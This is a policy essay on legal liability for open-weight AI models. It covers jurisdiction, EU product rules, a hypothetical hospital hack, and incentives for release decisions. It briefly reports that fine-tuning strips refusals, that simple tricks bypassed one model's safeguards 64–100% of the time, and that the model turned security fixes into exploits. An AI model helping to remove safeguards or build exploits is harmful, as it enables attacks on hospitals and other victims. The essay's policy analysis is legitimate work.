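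People who have the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on examples they choose. With modest skill, they can stop it refusing dangerous requests. A law that made developers prevent such changes would demand something technically infeasible, according to *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). But developers can test what a model does without safeguards before deciding whether to publish it.

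Some developers publish powerful models with weak safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released that summer. The model can find and exploit security flaws on its own, and simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, whose models resisted the same tricks.

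Recent measurements still put open models only months behind closed ones. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag in hacking is longer. In October 2026, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found for Epoch AI that GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

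The best closed models come mostly from rich American companies that victims can sue. But three to seven months after one of these models gains an ability, a similar ability may be available from a developer that American courts have little power over.

New AI abilities take longer to reach home computers. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even at half a byte each, those parameters would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what a gaming graphics card holds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore expects well-resourced groups to account for most misuse of the largest open models. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. Until then, most people who want to use a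 new ability have to rent computers, often from a company that a court can reach.

### Which defendants can a court reach?

To collect damages, victims need a court with power over the defendant, and the defendant must have assets that the court can seize. Amazon meets both conditions in the United States. Mistral, which is based in Paris, is easy to sue in the European Union, but Trout's figures suggest it could not pay for a very large accident.

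A court may lack power over a foreign company even if the company's product hurts someone in the court's state. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a metal-cutting machine made in England severed four of Robert Nicastro's fingers in New Jersey. An independent distributor had sold the machine in the United States, and the manufacturer had not aimed its business at New Jersey. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could not sue the manufacturer there.

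A laboratory that posts weights for anyone to download could make the same argument, though the argument would be weaker if the laboratory also sold subscriptions in the state. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would apply whenever a resident of the state suffers harm, but a state law cannot override the constitutional limits that the Court applied in Nicastro's case.

A victim who wins a lawsuit may still not collect damages. In the 2000s, American builders installed drywall from the Chinese company Taishan Gypsum that gave off sulphurous gases and corroded wiring. Taishan ignored the first lawsuit until the court had ruled against it. When it failed to attend a hearing about payment in 2014, a federal judge held it in contempt and barred it from doing business in the United States until it took part in the case. In 2019 it agreed to pay $248 million to settle most of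 the remaining claims.

A ban like this pressures a company that wants American customers. It would matter less to a laboratory that gives its model away, and it would not remove the copies Americans had already downloaded. Victims could also ask a Chinese court to enforce an American judgment. Chinese courts have enforced a few since 2017, but no treaty requires them to.

This problem also arises outside the United States. Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, patients can sue the local company, but it is legally unclear whether the American developer is also responsible.

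Individuals can be harder to reach than foreign companies. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) explains that open-source software has long escaped tort liability, partly because many contributors are unpaid, scattered and anonymous. Someone who runs a modified model on their own computer also leaves no record with its developer. Even if the police identify a person who misused a model, that person will usually be unable to pay damages. The threat of prison can deter people with no money, but only if they expect to be caught.

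### One attack and seven possible defendants

Suppose a Chinese laboratory publishes a model that is good at finding security flaws. Someone using a false name removes its safeguards and uploads the modified version to a download site. A small Texas start-up rents the modified model from an American cloud company and builds a network-testing tool on it. A French firm imports the tool and sells it in Europe. One customer uses the tool to shut down a hospital in Ohio and another in Lyon, and patients at each hospital suffer $20 million in injuries.

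| Possible defendant | What it did | What victims could collect |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Trained the model and published the weights | Little, unless it has assets nearby |
| Modifier | Removed the safeguards | Nothing while anonymous |
| Download site | Distributed the modified weights | $500m |
| Cloud company | Ran the modified model for paying customers | $5bn |
| Start-up | Built and sold the tool | $2m |
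| French importer | Sold the tool in Europe | $10m |
| Attacker | Shut down the hospitals | Nothing |

The patients in Ohio could argue that the laboratory was negligent to publish such a model. The laboratory would reply that two other people acted between the release and the injuries, one by modifying the model and the other by committing a crime. As in other misuse cases, much depends on whether the laboratory could have foreseen these actions. It could hardly claim to be surprised that someone removed the safeguards, since researchers have repeatedly shown how to do it.

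Courts have sometimes held that the owner of something dangerous must guard against other people's crimes. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which concerned a man killed by anthrax sent through the post. The Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory working with such material has a duty to protect the public from its theft and misuse. Publishing a model seems worse in one respect, because the developer hands it over deliberately. But models, like cars, have many harmless uses, and courts have held that car dealers need not check whether customers have driving licences.

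The computer scientist Andrew Ng has argued that liability should apply to particular applications of AI, not to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for misuse. He also rejects strict liability for misuse, giving the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack. He thinks few people would want the developer to pay merely because its model taught programming well. Under a negligence rule, the patients would have to show that publishing the model was unreasonable, perhaps because the laboratory never tested it with the safeguards removed.

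Product liability would apply to the laboratory only if its release counted as a commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan says a company arguably distributes a model commercially if it gives away the weights to increase demand for something else it sells. A release without a commercial motive almost certainly falls outside the rules. He warns that extending the rules to non-commercial releases could also cover a hobbyist who puts someone else's free model into an app.

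If someone modified a developer's model, the Future of Life Institute's bill would let the developer escape liability only by proving that the change was not reasonably foreseeable and was the legal cause of the harm. Changes that the developer should have known the release would enable don't qualify for this defence, so it would probably fail if the modifier had removed safeguards. It might succeed if the modifier had used secret military data to teach the model a new skill.

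Whoever modifies a model is morally more to blame than the laboratory, but is even harder to sue. Liability works better when the modifier is an established organisation. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases. He would hold the university liable for a wrong diagnosis, and the original developer only if it had reason to expect carelessness. *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, 2026) similarly argues that the law should treat fine-tuning as a separate stage between development and deployment, with its own liability.

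The download site and the cloud company both have the money to pay damages. The site stores files that other people upload. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users post, and the site would argue that this includes model weights. The cloud company runs the model itself, so it can monitor requests and close accounts much as a closed developer can. Section 230 seems to apply less well to answers that a company's own computers generate, though *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that the law does not address software in general.

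Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, both would be distributors because the definition includes businesses that host a model. The patients might therefore recover the full $20 million from either. Under existing negligence law, they would need to show that the company was careless, for example because it offered a model advertised as having no safeguards.

The start-up is the easiest to sue because it is American, chose a model without safeguards, and sold a hacking tool without checking who was buying. But its $2 million would cover only a tenth of the Ohio patients' losses.

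### The importer and the European exemption

The patients in Lyon would have different options if the tool went on sale after the European Union's new product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), took effect. The directive exempts non-commercial open-source software to avoid hindering innovation and research, according to heise's *manufacturers of software and AI soon be liable for their products*.

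The laboratory might not qualify for the exemption. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that free software can still count as commercial, for example when users provide personal data in exchange. A laboratory that publishes weights to attract paying customers might therefore lose the exemption. Open-weight models also may not count as open-source software. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none disclosed enough about its training data to meet the standard definition of open source.

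The exemption would not protect the start-up, because a company that builds free software into a commercial product is responsible for defects in that software, even if the people who wrote it are not. Since the start-up is outside the EU, the patients could sue the French importer instead. With $10 million, the importer could pay half of their losses.

If there were no importer, the patients could turn to other companies in a fixed order, according to Bird & Bird's *EU Revised Product Liability Directive 2024*. They would start with any representative the start-up had authorised in writing to act for it in the EU, then move to a fulfilment service provider, a business that handles tasks such as storing, packing and dispatching goods. If the patients could not identify any of these, they could ask the seller who supplied the tool to name a responsible company. A seller that failed to do so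 within a month would become liable itself, as Retail Insight Network's *EU product liability regulations* explains.

These rules work well for a toaster, which somebody has to bring into Europe and deliver. But anyone in Europe can download a model directly from a server abroad, so there may be no importer or warehouse. The download site might be a distributor, but the directive's introduction says that putting free software on an open repository doesn't normally count as placing it on the market.

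Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. Where no product safety rule defines a substantial modification, a change qualifies only if it increases the risk or creates a new one and the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee the change. This could reward a laboratory for writing a narrow assessment, because a laboratory whose assessment discusses people removing the safeguards will find it harder to blame the modifier.

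Another rule may favour open developers. A manufacturer can be liable for defects that appear after the sale if it still controls the product, for instance because it can send updates. A closed developer keeps that control, but one that publishes its weights gives up most of it and may escape liability for later defects.

National laws could settle some of these questions, though perhaps not all in the same way. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only about a third of member states had published draft laws by June, and that the drafts already differed. The directive also lets member states use compensation funds to compensate victims when no liable party can pay.

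If the attacker had downloaded the modified model and run it without help, the start-up, the cloud company and the importer would not be involved in the case. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting open models, acknowledges that liability creates incentives for commercial companies but leaves non-commercial misuse unaddressed.

### Would liability improve decisions about release?

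Suppose a developer estimates a 5% chance that its new model has a hidden ability that would let criminals cause $10 million of harm a month. If the model is closed, the developer expects to notice and fix the problem in two months, after $20 million of harm. If the weights are public, the harm continues until defenders have adapted, which takes two years, and reaches $240 million. The expected harm is $1 million for the closed model and $12 million for the open one.

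If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would publish the weights only if publishing them was worth more to it than the extra $11 million. The main argument for holding open-weight developers liable is that they would then have to consider that they cannot undo a release.

But the developer receives only part of the benefit. If publishing the weights is worth $5 million to the developer and $30 million to other people, society gains $24 million after subtracting the extra harm. A developer liable for that harm would lose $6 million, so it would keep the model closed. Ramakrishnan makes this objection to strict liability in general, and it is especially strong for a product that a company gives away. Independent researchers often need the weights to study how a model works and whether it is safe, and open models reduce the power of a few large companies.

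A negligence standard avoids the problem in principle, because a release that does more good than harm is not careless. But a jury would have to weigh a patient's injury against benefits spread across thousands of people who are not in court.

Legal scholars disagree about whether free models deserve special treatment. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would exempt fully open, non-commercial systems to encourage their development, though he accepts that this may increase misuse. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares such exemptions to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. A charity hospital that operates on the wrong leg must compensate the patient, and Choi sees no reason to treat donated software differently.

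The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, wants the law to target people who misuse AI and not those who make the tools. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* argues that existing law can do this. That is true when the culprit is a bank or an employer, but existing law offers little to the patients in Ohio, whose attacker has no money. *Responsibility follows control* takes a more moderate view, in which developers answer for training and release, product builders for how they deploy a model, and users for deliberate misuse. Since only the developer decides whether to publish the weights, this principle supports holding it liable for a careless release.

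Liability could also leave open models to developers that courts cannot reach. This has partly happened already, since by Raschka's figures the best Chinese open model was about three months ahead of the best American one. If Amazon had kept Ergo closed, most criminals could have used Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. If 80% of the misuse in the example moved to a foreign model, withholding the American model would prevent about $2.4 million of expected harm instead of $12 million, and its users would still lose their $30 million benefit.

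A model as good as the best closed ones is different, because no foreign open model could replace it yet. Publishing it would give criminals its abilities months earlier. Liability for release would therefore do the most good at the frontier and little below it. Courts could reflect this by asking how much danger a release added to what was already available. But a model that scores as average on a general index could still be the best available at designing a pathogen.

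A developer worried about liability could also choose something between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue in *Unbundling AI Openness* that treating models as either open or closed is a dangerous oversimplification. The developer could give the weights to vetted researchers six months before publishing them, which would preserve much of the safety research. The delay would give defenders time to use the model to fix their own systems, but small businesses would lose more from it than researchers would.

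### Can hosts and the owners of vulnerable systems do the job instead?

If the law can't reach the developer, it can still make cloud companies check what their customers do with open models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests a mild version, in which governments encourage hosting companies and model repositories to adopt guidance for people who modify models. Liability would go further, because a cloud company that expected to pay damages for attacks would refuse to run models without safeguards or charge more to run them.

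Criminals could respond by moving to a host abroad, or by renting bare computers and installing the model themselves. A cloud company can see much less of what customers do on those computers, and closer inspection would intrude on all its honest customers.

Owners of vulnerable systems can reduce the harm by installing security fixes quickly, whichever model a criminal uses. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 worked backwards from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users of its Firefox browser. The model built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. A software maker could shorten the time users are exposed by sending out fixes as soon as it publishes them, and a hospital could install them the same day.

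Suppose open models enable $10 million of break-ins a month. Cloud companies that a court can reach stop half of the attacks on their own services, and faster fixes stop 40% of the rest.

| How criminals run the model | Harm stopped by cloud companies | Harm stopped by faster fixes | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% use reachable cloud companies, and nobody they block goes elsewhere | $3m | $2.8m | $4.2m |
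| 60% use them, and half of those blocked go elsewhere | $1.5m | $3.4m | $5.1m |
| 10% use them, and half of those blocked go elsewhere | $0.25m | $3.9m | $5.85m |

The last row shows what might happen once the model fits on a home computer. The cloud companies' efforts then make almost no difference, but faster fixes help as much as before. This is a good reason to put a duty on software makers and hospitals as well as hosts.

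Negligence law may already impose some of this duty. A hospital owes its patients reasonable care, and a court could well find it careless to leave a known flaw open for months. But a small hospital may not be able to afford a security team, and paying damages would leave it less money to care for other patients. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends public investment in resilience alongside safeguards and rules on how people use models. This mix would suit hospitals better than lawsuits alone. The law could require start-ups that build on open models to carry insurance, because victims can prove carelessness most easily against these firms but are least likely to collect damages from them.

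None of these duties would help as much against a biological attack. A software maker can fix a browser in days, but nobody can quickly protect a whole population against a new pathogen. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could refuse suspicious orders, and a court could hold them liable if they didn't. If an attacker found a supplier that didn't screen orders, the remaining defendants would be much like those in the hospital case: a foreign laboratory, an anonymous modifier and a criminal with no money.
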